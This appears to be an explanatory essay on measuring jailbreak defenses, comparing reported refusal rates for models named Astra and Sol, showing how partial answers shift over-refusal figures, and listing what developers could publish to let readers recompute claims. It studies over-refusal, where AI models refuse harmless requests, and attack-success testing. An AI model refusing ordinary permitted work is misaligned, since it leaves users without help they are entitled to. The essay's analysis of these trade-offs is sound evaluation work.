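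OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for Sol. It credits new training techniques and lists this as a gain in the model's own refusals, so the figure probably excludes the separate classifiers that also check traffic. To judge the gain, a security professional would want both models' refusal rates on harmless security questions, with the classifiers on. The type of account also matters, because OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it considers higher risk.

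OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a useful dated change log. Six days after publication, the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Refusal rates need a dated change log too, because providers change their filters.

Each company produced these figures with its own prompts, so they can't be used to rank models from different companies. Outside tests can be used for that, and Jordan's comes closest to a shared set of over-refusal results for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

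### Safe completions and partial answers

OpenAI used to score safety and over-refusal with two yes-or-no checks. A response passed "not_unsafe" if it contained nothing that violated OpenAI's policies, and "not_overrefuse" if it complied with a harmless request. These checks work well if a model either answers or refuses.

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can, instead of deciding only whether to refuse. If a user asks how burglars get past a common type of alarm, the model might explain which weaknesses a homeowner should fix but leave out the steps for exploiting them. That is more useful than a refusal for many users, including homeowners, but an installer who needs the technical details still doesn't get them.

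Partial answers make the over-refusal rate depend on how the tester counts them. Suppose two models get the same 1,000 harmless requests:

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 900 | 20 | 80 |
| Newer model | 870 | 110 | 20 |

Over-refusal falls from 8% to 2% if partial answers count as compliance, but rises from 10% to 13% if they count as refusals. The newer model refuses outright far less often, but it also fully answers fewer requests. Besides counts of full answers, partial answers and refusals, a rating of how useful the partial answers were would help, since some are nearly complete and others are in effect polite refusals.

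The same problem affects attack results, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be safe. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 8.5% of attacks succeeded. If the judge identified refusals correctly, at most 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra and at most 41% against Sol. The actual drop in attack success could be much smaller than those limits suggest. If 30 of Sol's 41 points were safe partial answers and all of Astra's 8.5 points were harmful, attack success fell only from 11% to 8.5%. The drop could also be larger in relative terms, if most of Sol's answers were harmful and most of Astra's were not. Judging whether each answer was harmful, rather than only whether it was a refusal, could show the actual change.

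### Reasons for leaving costs out

Companies have a good reason not to publish users' requests, which may contain private or identifying information. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold counts. Sharma and colleagues reported the result for 5,000 private conversations without printing any of them, and a company can do the same with counts broken down by subject or product. It can also test its defense on a public set, such as XSTest or a labeled sample of WildChat, and publish all the prompts and results.

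The lack of an agreed set of harmless requests makes papers hard to compare. One set is unlikely ever to suit every system, because a deployed chatbot, a coding agent and a biology assistant get different requests. This is only a small problem within a single paper, where researchers can test the system with and without the defense on two or three existing sets, as Dang and colleagues and *Beyond the Prompt* did, and report each set separately.

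Limited computing power is a better excuse for weak attack tests than for weak refusal tests, because harmless prompts need no search. Coalson and Hong understandably halved the number of prompts for one slow attack on their largest model. An attack allowed 25 tries at each of 200 goals can require 5,000 model responses, whereas running all 250 harmless XSTest prompts with and without a defense takes 500. Human labeling is more expensive, but most teams that can afford to retrain several models can also afford a few hundred labels.

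Security is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, exact thresholds, and lists of harmless prompts that only just trigger a filter, because an attacker could use them to find the filter's limits. A refusal rate on a public prompt set reveals very little, since anyone with an account can send the same prompts and count the blocks. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it published the new filter's success rate against the reported technique but no figure for the extra false alarms. Security doesn't explain that omission, because if the success rate was safe to release, an overall figure for the extra false alarms probably was too.

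A developer may also prefer not to publish a number that makes its defense look worse. The omissions are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with habit, since many of the benchmarks these teams use never measured the downsides of a defense, such as over-refusal.

### What a reader needs to recompute a claim

Most of the missing information would fit on one page. For any claim that a defense makes a model harder to jailbreak, the developers could publish:

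- the model version, system prompt, date, type of account, and which filters and fallback models were on, for the defended system and for each baseline
- the number of harmful goals, the attempts allowed for each, the number that succeeded against each system, and whether the attackers could adapt to the defense
- the name and size of each set of harmless requests, with counts of full answers, partial answers, refusals, filter blocks and unusable responses for each system
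- the number of harmless requests that changed from answered to refused, and from refused to answered, when the defense was added
- the judge's model and instructions, and its error rates on a sample of responses from each system that people have labeled
- scores on ordinary tasks with and without the defense, and the added delay and computation in absolute units
- the threshold or training setting used, and the data on which the developers chose it.
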